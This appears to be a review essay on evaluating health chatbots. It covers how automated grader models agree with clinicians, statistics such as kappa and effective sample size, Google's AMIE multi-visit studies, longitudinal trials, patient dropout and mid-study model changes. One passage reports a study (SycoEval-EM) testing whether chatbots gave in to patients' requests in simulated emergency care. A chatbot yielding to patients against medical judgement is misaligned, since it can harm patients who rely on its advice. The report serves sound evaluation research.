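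Even when a grader and a clinician both rated a reply incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing in only 24.6% of cases. In one example, the clinician identified a missing warning about weights that could fall on the user's abdomen, while the grader listed missing warnings about conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

The study does not show that checklists written by clinicians fail. A model wrote the checklists for one of the two datasets. Clinicians wrote them for the other, HealthBench, but the researchers excluded those results because the reference verdicts came from an automated grader using the same criteria.

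*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human labels made automated graders agree more with each other but not more with people. Agreement among several graders is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

### Why raw agreement can mislead

The simplest check on a grader is to count how often it agrees with a clinician. In a hypothetical example, both judge whether the same 100 replies tell the patient when to seek urgent care.

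| | Grader: yes | Grader: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician: yes | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Clinician: no | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The grader and the clinician agree on 84 of the 100 replies, but the grader found only 2 of the 10 that lacked the warning, which are the ones it is meant to find. A grader that always said the warning was present would agree with the clinician on 90 replies and find none of those 10.

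*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement, 0.84, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if the clinician and the grader had each given the same number of yeses and noes at random. Both say yes 90% of the time, so by chance they would both say yes in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both say no in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. *p*<sub>e</sub> is therefore 0.82, and kappa is 0.02 / 0.18, or 0.11. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If both had said yes to half of the replies and still agreed on 84%, kappa would be 0.68.

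Kappa can understate agreement when nearly every score is the same. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of people gave identical scores to 97% of items on one measure, yet kappa was −0.01. Almost every item received the top score, so a few differences were enough to remove any agreement beyond chance. Researchers should therefore report the full table of verdicts along with kappa.

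Another common measure is *macro F1*, which scores the yeses and the noes separately and averages the results. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calculates the score for each verdict by doubling the number of shared verdicts, then dividing by that doubled number plus all the disagreements. In the example, this is 164/180, or 0.91, for yes and 4/20, or 0.20, for no. The average is 0.56, well below the 84% agreement, because the low score for noes counts as much as the high score for yeses.

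### How well graders agree with clinicians

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies published between January 2023 and February 2026. Median raw agreement between the model graders and experts was 83% in the 13 studies compared on that measure, and kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in the ten studies compared on kappa. Agreement tended to be lower on subjective tasks such as mental health counselling. It also depends on how the expert standard is defined, since one grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

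DischargeSim has the lowest kappa in the review. Yao and colleagues had two clinicians choose the better of two discharge conversations, and their grader matched the clinicians' preferences 79.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.59. The two clinicians matched each other 85.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.72.

Agreement between physicians limits how well any grader can do, because a grader cannot match two physicians who disagree. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 rubric items (kappa 0.51). *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) estimates that physicians disagree in about 22.5% of cases, and argues that this explains why HealthBench's original grader, GPT-4.1, reached a macro F1 of only 0.709.

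Newer graders can match physicians on this measure. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B on 29,511 HealthBench judgments and found a macro F1 of 0.698, compared with 0.672 for individual physicians. But the choice of grader still changes the results. When the researchers scored a model that OpenAI had already tested, their grader scored it 6.4 points lower than OpenAI's on one subset but higher on the full set. A fixed adjustment cannot correct for this, so HealthBench scores from different graders are not comparable.

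Average agreement can also hide criteria that a grader cannot apply. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) examined replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Three graders reached kappas between 0.56 and 0.75 against the clinicians' consensus. A majority vote of the three reached 0.74, no better than the best single grader. Its kappa on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97. A developer could rely on the majority vote to detect a missing referral, but not a reply that embellishes a delusion.

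### Whole conversations and single replies

Whole conversations are probably harder to grade than single replies. A grader has to notice, for instance, that the advice in the ninth reply ignores something the patient said in her second message. According to *RankJudge* (2026), early checks of automated graders used single-turn material, so good results from those checks do not show that the graders can judge whole conversations.

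The studies of health conversations suggest that how well automated graders perform depends more on the type of question than on the length of the text. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether models gave in to patients' requests in simulated emergency care. Two physicians rated 95 whole conversations. On whether the model had given in, a panel of three graders agreed with the physicians (kappas of 0.94 and 0.96) about as closely as the physicians agreed with each other (0.94). But the panel never used the label for avoiding the issue, which the physicians applied to 5.3% and 10.5% of the conversations. Missing evasion would matter when testing a chatbot that neither refuses nor answers.

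Jang and colleagues provide a comparison within the same conversations:

| What the grader judged | Measure | Grader and physicians | Physicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality of the conversation | Rank correlation | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Whether the chatbot covered each topic | Kappa | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Whether the simulated patient's answers were correct | Weighted kappa | 0.62 | 0.82 |
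| Whether each piece of advice was appropriate, questionable or harmful | Weighted kappa | 0.41 | 0.59 |

Weighted kappa penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. The grader agreed with the physicians much more on specific questions than on overall quality, but the physicians hardly agreed with each other on which conversations were better. The measures are not directly comparable, and most conversations scored near the top, which makes the conversations hard to rank. The grader's errors on harm were mostly cases where it called acceptable advice harmful.

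Grading single replies does not guarantee reliable results. DeLucia and colleagues studied only single replies and found graders close to chance, whereas the grading panel that Vatanparvar and colleagues used scored whole conversations and usually came within one point of the clinicians' average. A fair comparison would require the same graders and clinicians to apply one criterion both to whole conversations and to the separate replies within them, and none of these studies did that. An evaluator can also break the grading of a long conversation into specific questions, such as whether the chatbot learned of Ruth's cancer and whether it told her when to go to hospital.

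### Agreement with patients

All the agreement figures above compare graders with clinicians or other trained raters. Clinicians are the right people to judge whether advice is safe, but they cannot tell whether Ruth understood it, felt able to act on it or found it too cold. Patients also disagree with each other, as the caregivers did when some wanted more empathy and others wanted less from the same chatbot. A grader that matched the average patient rating could therefore still be wrong about many patients.

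*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* provides the nearest evidence, though it did not involve health. People gave varied ratings on eight aspects of quality, whereas simulated users were uniformly more positive. If simulated patients have the same tendency, a chatbot that leaves real patients dissatisfied could receive good reviews in testing. A health study could check this by having patients rate their own conversations and a grader rate the same transcripts, then comparing the two ratings for each patient. It should also ask patients what they intend to do next, because a patient can be satisfied and still misunderstand the advice.

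## Studies that follow patients across visits

A patient can leave a conversation satisfied and well informed but stop taking her tablets four months later, and researchers will only find out if they follow up. Repeated contact also tests the chatbot in ways a single conversation cannot.

Following patients across visits shows whether advice stays consistent as treatment changes. The right advice about Ruth's fever differs between month 3 and year 2, and the chatbot needs to explain why, or the later advice will look like a mistake. Repeated contact also shows whether errors are noticed. If the chatbot overlooks the paroxetine in month 9 and Ruth mentions in month 10 that she has picked up a new packet, it has a second chance to warn her. An error that lasts a month does less harm than one that lasts five years, so an evaluator should record how long each error goes uncorrected. Following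 patients over time also makes it possible to measure changes in trust, health and adherence (whether patients take their medicines as agreed), which take weeks or months.

Some studies follow a patient's health after a single conversation with a chatbot. They can show whether the chatbot was right, but not how it handles the patient's next visit.

### Three visits with patient actors

*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Saab, Stutz and colleagues, *Nature*, June 2026) reports the most thorough test over several visits. The study compared 21 primary care physicians with AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a research system from Google. AMIE combines two programs, one that chats with the patient and one that reads clinical guidelines and drafts a plan of tests and treatments. It keeps a record of the patient's history, likely diagnoses and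 current plan from one visit to the next.

*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025, preprint) compares AMIE with physicians on scenarios of three visits each. Clinicians in Canada and India wrote the 100 scenarios, 20 in each of five areas of medicine, such as cardiology and neurology. At the second and third visits, the patient brings test results, new symptoms or news of how the treatment is working. In many scenarios, the patient does not share everything truthfully or has several illnesses whose treatments conflict. A trained actor played each scenario twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with a physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. Specialists then rated the consultations and plans, also without knowing whose they were.

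The journal's *Peer Review File*, which contains the referees' reports and the researchers' replies, lists the revised ratings. The table shows, for five of the 15 measures, the percentage of scenarios with a favourable rating.

| Measure | Visit 1: AMIE / physicians | Visit 2: AMIE / physicians | Visit 3: AMIE / physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan appropriate overall | 95 / 72 | 96 / 80 | 98 / 81 |
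| Plan free of significant error | 96 / 90 | 96 / 91 | 98 / 89 |
| Appropriate treatments recommended | 87 / 66 | 90 / 62 | 94 / 71 |
| Treatments precise enough to act on | 96 / 62 | 95 / 65 | 95 / 67 |
| Suitable guidelines selected | 91 / 87 | 92 / 94 | 91 / 92 |

AMIE did significantly better than the physicians in 26 of the 45 comparisons (15 measures at three visits), and the physicians did significantly better in none. Its clearest advantage was precision, meaning that it named the drug, dose and duration where a physician might write only "an antibiotic". The paper's abstract more modestly describes AMIE's management reasoning as "non-inferior", meaning no worse than the physicians'.

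The result also depended on the number of raters. In the preprint, one specialist rated each case, and AMIE's plans were rated significantly more appropriate than the physicians' only at the first visit. The physicians seemed to catch up later. Using the median of three specialists' ratings per case, AMIE's plans were significantly more appropriate at all three visits.

The study is good evidence that a system can revise a plan when new information arrives, but much weaker evidence about memory. The scenarios cover weeks or months, but the actual visits were only about two days apart, and the physicians could reread transcripts of earlier visits. Palepu and colleagues had the specialists rate whether AMIE and the physicians remembered earlier visits, but this rating is not among the 15 measures.

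The totals also cannot show whether AMIE corrected its own errors. Its plan was inappropriate in five scenarios at the first visit and four at the second. AMIE may have repeated four of its original mistakes, or it may have fixed all five and made new ones in four other scenarios. Counting how many first-visit errors remained at the third visit would show whether AMIE corrected them, without requiring new consultations.

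### What the referees questioned

One referee doubted that the physicians were a fair baseline. In a sample case about rheumatoid arthritis, the physician jumped to a conclusion without asking further questions, and colleagues who saw the case shared the referee's concern. The researchers replied that they had chosen the samples to show strengths and weaknesses on both sides, and that physicians also vary in practice. Both points are reasonable, but physicians don't usually work by typed chat with strangers, which may have lowered their scores. The referee also tried AMIE and found it slow, with so many questions that it resembled a medical student. The researchers eventually agreed to release the scenarios, so others can judge the baseline.

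Another referee pointed out that the guidelines came from the United Kingdom, while the physicians practised in Canada and India. The physicians could consult the guidelines, with no time limit after each conversation, but were probably less familiar with them than with those of their own countries. This matters most for measures of agreement with guidelines.

The referees also found problems that the ratings could miss. In one case, AMIE's intermediate reasoning included a warning for a patient with depression about symptoms of heart attack and stroke, which were unrelated to the treatment. The warning did not reach the final plan, but similar faulty reasoning could lead to a wrong plan another time. When a referee asked how often such errors occur, the researchers replied that finding out would require specialists to review more than 1,200 lengthy reasoning records, which was beyond the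 scope of the study.

The preprint reported that 100% of AMIE's plans and 98% of the physicians' plans had appropriate follow-up at the first visit, with a p-value below 0.001, which is too low for a difference of two scenarios in 100. A question about the statistics led to the discovery of a software error that had affected five of the 45 tests. After the correction, AMIE no longer had a significant advantage in follow-up at any visit.

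The most important objection was that newer general models may have made AMIE's special design unnecessary. The version in the study used Gemini 1.5 Flash with extra medical training. At the referees' request, the researchers repeated the consultations in a simulation, with language models as patients and graders, and compared 12 combinations of model and design. One referee noted that the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, without extra medical training, substantially outperformed the version in the study. On a separate test of medication knowledge, GPT-5 and a newer version of AMIE both scored 76.3% when they could consult drug labels. The study therefore provides evidence of what language models can do over three visits, but not that they need AMIE's design to do it.

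The scenarios now also serve as a benchmark. *ResidencyRL* (2026) describes a test of a medical agent on 120 scenarios, or 360 visits, with a simulated patient in place of the actors. The scenarios are the 100 from the study and 20 that the AMIE researchers had used for validation. Using a simulated patient makes the test cheap enough to repeat for each new model, but it brings back the doubts about whether simulated patients behave like real ones.

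### One conversation and an eight-week check

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) also tested AMIE in conversations with real patients, at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. Alphabet, Google's parent company, or a subsidiary funded this study and the one in *Nature*, and employs many of the researchers.

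Each patient had an urgent care appointment for a single, non-emergency complaint. Up to five days before the appointment, they had a text chat with AMIE, which asked about the problem and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician. A physician watched every chat live and could stop it if, for example, the advice might cause harm. The clinician then received the transcript. Of the 100 patients who completed a chat, the analysis covers the 98 who attended their appointment.

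The supervising physicians never had to stop any of the 100 chats. This is reassuring but does not prove that stops would be rare. If 3% of chats needed to be stopped, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no stops in 100 chats. The physicians did interject three times, once because AMIE described a past operation as upcoming.

Eight weeks after each appointment, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's suggestions read the patient's medical record to establish the final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included that diagnosis, or something very close, in 88 of the 98 cases (90%). It was among the first three in 75% of cases and first in 56%.

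The delay improves the check because test results and specialists' opinions arrive after the appointment, but the final diagnosis was not always independent of AMIE. A test confirmed only 46 of the 98 diagnoses. The other 52 rested on a clinician's judgment, and the clinician who saw the patient had usually been able to read AMIE's list first. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat lower, though still high, in the test-confirmed cases.

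Specialists blinded to the source rated AMIE's and the clinicians' diagnoses and plans as similar overall, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had the advantage of being able to examine the patient, read the medical record and see AMIE's transcript.

Patients' attitudes towards AI improved after the chat and were still better after the appointment. But the study had no comparison group, so the change might also reflect reassurance from the physician who talked to each patient as soon as the chat ended. Patients also received $25 to $50 for taking part. Even then, fewer than half felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. Their trust ratings were consistently lower than those actors gave in earlier AMIE studies. Actors have no private information at stake, so tests with them probably overstate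 how much patients will trust a system.

Because each patient talked to AMIE only once, the study did not test whether AMIE would notice an error at a second meeting. Google has since begun a larger study with Included Health, a US healthcare provider. It will compare AI with standard clinical practice for patients across the country (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026, *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*), so it will have the comparison group that the Boston study lacked.

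### Chatbots for people with cancer

Cancer patients have the most obvious need for a chatbot that can follow them over time. Jeong, Cha and Suh (2026), in *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, searched eight databases for studies of such systems and narrowed 1,752 records to eight studies.

None of the eight studies in the review evaluated whether the chatbot kept a conversation coherent or retained what the patient had said. Only two described any way for the chatbot to remember earlier messages. Five mainly described how the researchers had built the chatbot, and only one had a control group. The review's definition of "multi-turn" was broad and included systems that developers had merely intended for continuing conversation.

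One of the eight appears to be a German study, *Evaluating a Chatbot as a Companion for Patients With Breast Cancer* (Boie, Glastetter and colleagues, 2025). The study tested the chatbot only on single questions, though the paper calls it a companion. A patient organisation supplied 118 real questions, and the researchers asked the chatbot each of the 104 medical ones once. An expert rated 87.5% of the answers as correct, 69.2% as complete and 5.8% as potentially harmful. Some of the incomplete answers lacked details about hormone treatment or the schedule of check-ups, which Ruth would keep asking a chatbot about for years.

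Another pilot, *Empowering pediatric, adolescent, and young adult patients with cancer*, limited conversations to four turns to avoid technical errors. The researchers acknowledge that they therefore could not assess continuity. Newer models can take in far more text, so the limit is no longer necessary.

### Trials that lasted weeks or months

Trials in other illnesses have followed patients for longer, although they rarely examine the conversations. *Interactive Virtual Assistant for Health Promotion Among Older Adults* (2026), a randomised trial of a smart speaker for people with type 2 diabetes, found one of the clearest benefits. After 12 weeks, HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the previous two to three months, was 7.56% in the smart speaker group and 8.04% under usual care. Blood pressure and cholesterol did not differ between the groups.

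Longer trials have had less consistent results. *Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* (2025) reports on automated calls over six months. Patients completed four of seven calls on average and found 88.4% of the calls they completed useful, but the main outcome did not differ significantly from the control group's. The trial recruited only 27% of the planned number of patients, so it could easily have missed a real benefit.

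Blood pressure trials show why a comparison group matters. *Effectiveness of chatbot interventions in individuals for hypertension management* (2026) reviews nine studies, five of which reported blood pressure. In one trial, people using an app had a statistically significant drop in their average upper reading, from 138 to 135, but the drop was not significantly different from the change in the control group. With another program, the probability of controlled blood pressure was 13.5% higher than with usual care at six months and 16% higher at twelve. One of the five studies dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, so the review includes programs unlike those patients use now.

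*Artificial intelligence–based chatbots to enhance medication adherence* (2026) combines six randomised trials. Chatbots improved adherence by 0.69 standard deviations on average, a fairly large effect. The average improvement was 1.23 in the two trials that lasted less than six months and 0.45 in the four longer ones, where it was not statistically significant. The benefit may fade as the novelty wears off, but the shorter and longer trials had different patients and chatbots, so showing this would require measuring the same patients early and late. The results of the six trials also varied far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to what any one chatbot would achieve.

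The evidence in cancer care is similarly mixed. *Artificial intelligence to meet the psychosocial needs of cancer patients* (2026) reviews randomised trials of chatbots and other AI tools. A counselling tool that used ChatGPT reduced anxiety and depression before chemotherapy, and a pain app reduced pain-related hospital stays among people with advanced cancer. As with the phone calls, patients liked Nurse AMIE, a voice assistant unrelated to Google's system, but it had no significant effect on distress, symptoms or quality of life.

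In mental health, *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* cites a randomised trial in which a chatbot reduced students' anxiety more than a waiting list did, and the benefit remained four weeks later. A waiting list offers no help, so the trial cannot show whether the chatbot was better than a leaflet or a weekly phone call. In the observational study *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026) followed users of a mental health chatbot called Clare over four and eight weeks. The 527 initial users reported high distress. People tend to seek help when they feel worst, and many then improve anyway, so a fall in distress among such users would be weak evidence that the chatbot had helped.

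In long trials, people in the control group can also use a public chatbot on their own. In the Boston study, 24% of patients had already used one for their health. Suppose a trial's chatbot raises the share of patients who take their tablets by 10 percentage points. If 30% of the control group gets the same benefit from another chatbot, the trial will measure a difference of only 7 points. Researchers should ask control patients about their chatbot use at every follow-up.

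### How much repeated conversations count

An evaluator learns less from twelve conversations with Ruth than from one conversation with each of twelve women. Ruth always writes briefly, takes paroxetine and has the same oncologist, so a chatbot that fails her once is likely to fail her again. The *within-patient correlation*, ρ, measures how similar the results of one patient's conversations are. It is 0 when they are no more alike than those of different patients, and 1 when they are all the same, in which case the conversations after the first add no information.

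For *N* patients with *m* conversations each, the number of independent conversations that would carry the same information about the average result is:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N \times m}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

With 200 patients, 12 conversations each and a correlation of 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 11 × 0.3 = 4.3, so the 2,400 conversations are equivalent to about 560 independent ones. The table shows how this effective sample size changes with the number of patients at the same correlation.

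| Patients | Conversations each | Total conversations | Equivalent independent conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 200 | 12 | 2,400 | 558 |
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 637 |
| 400 | 6 | 2,400 | 960 |
| 800 | 3 | 2,400 | 1,500 |
| 2,400 | 1 | 2,400 | 2,400 |

If the correlation between conversations with the same patient is 0.3, a study of 200 patients can never provide the equivalent of more than 200 / 0.3, or 667, independent conversations, however often the patients talk to the chatbot. Recruiting more patients helps far more than recording more conversations with each one.

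An analysis that ignores the correlation will understate the margin of error. Suppose the chatbot's advice was safe in 80% of the 2,400 conversations. Treating the conversations as independent gives a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points, but the correct margin is 3.3. A researcher who used the smaller margin to compare two chatbots could report a difference that is only noise.

The same correlation helps when the question is how patients change, because each patient serves as their own comparison, which removes much of the variation between people. With a correlation of 0.3, measuring 200 patients in month 1 and again in month 12 estimates the average change as precisely as measuring 286 people in month 1 and a different 286 in month 12. An evaluator estimating an average safety rate should therefore recruit many patients, while one studying changes in trust or adherence needs to measure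 the same patients again, preferably when their treatment changes.

Using a single correlation for all of a patient's conversations is a simplification, since two conversations in the same week are usually more alike than two a year apart. Results may also be correlated across patients. In the *Nature* study, 21 physicians handled 100 scenarios, or about five each, so one weak physician could lower the results in several of them. The study tested each visit separately, which avoided treating the three visits per scenario as 300 independent cases. *ResidencyRL* likewise uses the 120 scenarios, not the 360 visits, as the unit of its statistical tests.

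### Patients who leave

In *Long-term lifestyle monitoring adherence in patients after cardiac intervention*, 43 of 100 heart patients dropped out within a year. Only 16 of those 43 were still supplying chatbot data in the second quarter. Across all patients, the median rate of chatbot use fell from 64% in the first quarter to 54% in the last. Use of a health watch, which takes less effort than answering messages, fell from 90% to 75%. Chatbots do not necessarily keep people involved longer than other programmes. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* (2026), which combines 11 studies, reports no significant difference in adherence between the chatbot and control groups.

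Losing data is the smaller problem when patients drop out. If half of the 200 patients in the earlier example leave after their third conversation and the others complete all twelve, the total falls from 2,400 conversations to 1,500. But the equivalent number of independent conversations falls only from about 560 to 470, because each patient's later conversations add little information.

The larger problem is that patients who drop out may differ from those who stay. Suppose a chatbot helps 120 of 200 patients, or 60%. Over the year, 20 of those 120 drop out, as do 60 of the other 80. The chatbot helped 100 of the 120 patients who remain, so the final survey gives a success rate of 83%, a rise of 23 points from the first survey, although the chatbot has not improved.

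The bias can also go the other way. Ruth might stop writing because she feels well, because she is in hospital, or because the chatbot gave her bad advice, and each reason requires a different correction. Researchers should ask people why they left and, with their consent, keep checking their medical records. Brodeur and colleagues did this for the two patients who missed their appointments. One patient's symptoms had cleared up, and the other could not legally have a remote appointment because she was outside Massachusetts. Neither came to harm, according to their records.

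### Models replaced during the study

Unlike a drug, a chatbot may change during a trial. After 50 conversations in the Boston study, Brodeur and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because patients were waiting too long for replies. They expected little loss of quality, but the study was too small to check. With about 49 patients on each model, the margin of error for the difference in first-choice accuracy is about 20 percentage points. A drop from 64% to 48% would fit the published average of 56% and still not be statistically significant. Payment to patients also rose midway through the study, so the two halves may have attracted different people.

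Developers will almost certainly update a chatbot during a longer study, and a control group does not remove the problem this creates. If patients' trust falls after an update in month 6, the cause could be the update or the six months of treatment. Enrolling patients over a whole year makes it easier to tell the two apart, because the update then reaches some patients in their first month and others in their tenth.

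Researchers can also keep the old version running and randomly assign half of the patients to the new one for a few weeks. If that is impossible, they can at least record which version wrote each reply. A chatbot with memory needs an extra check, because the new version will use notes that the old one wrote. Before the switch, a tester could give both versions the same stored history for Ruth, ask each about the hot flushes, and check whether both still give the warning about paroxetine.

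Freezing the model for the whole study avoids these complications, but the results may then describe a system that patients no longer use. The randomised trial in *Preliminary Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Powered Chatbot for Osteoporosis Self-Management Education* (Huang, Xin and colleagues, 2026) ran from February 2024 to March 2025, and the paper appeared in June 2026, more than a year after the last conversations. One compromise is to freeze the model for the main comparison and run each new version through the study's saved cases when it comes out. This would give researchers trial evidence about the old version and a quick check of whether the new one still gives the same safe advice.
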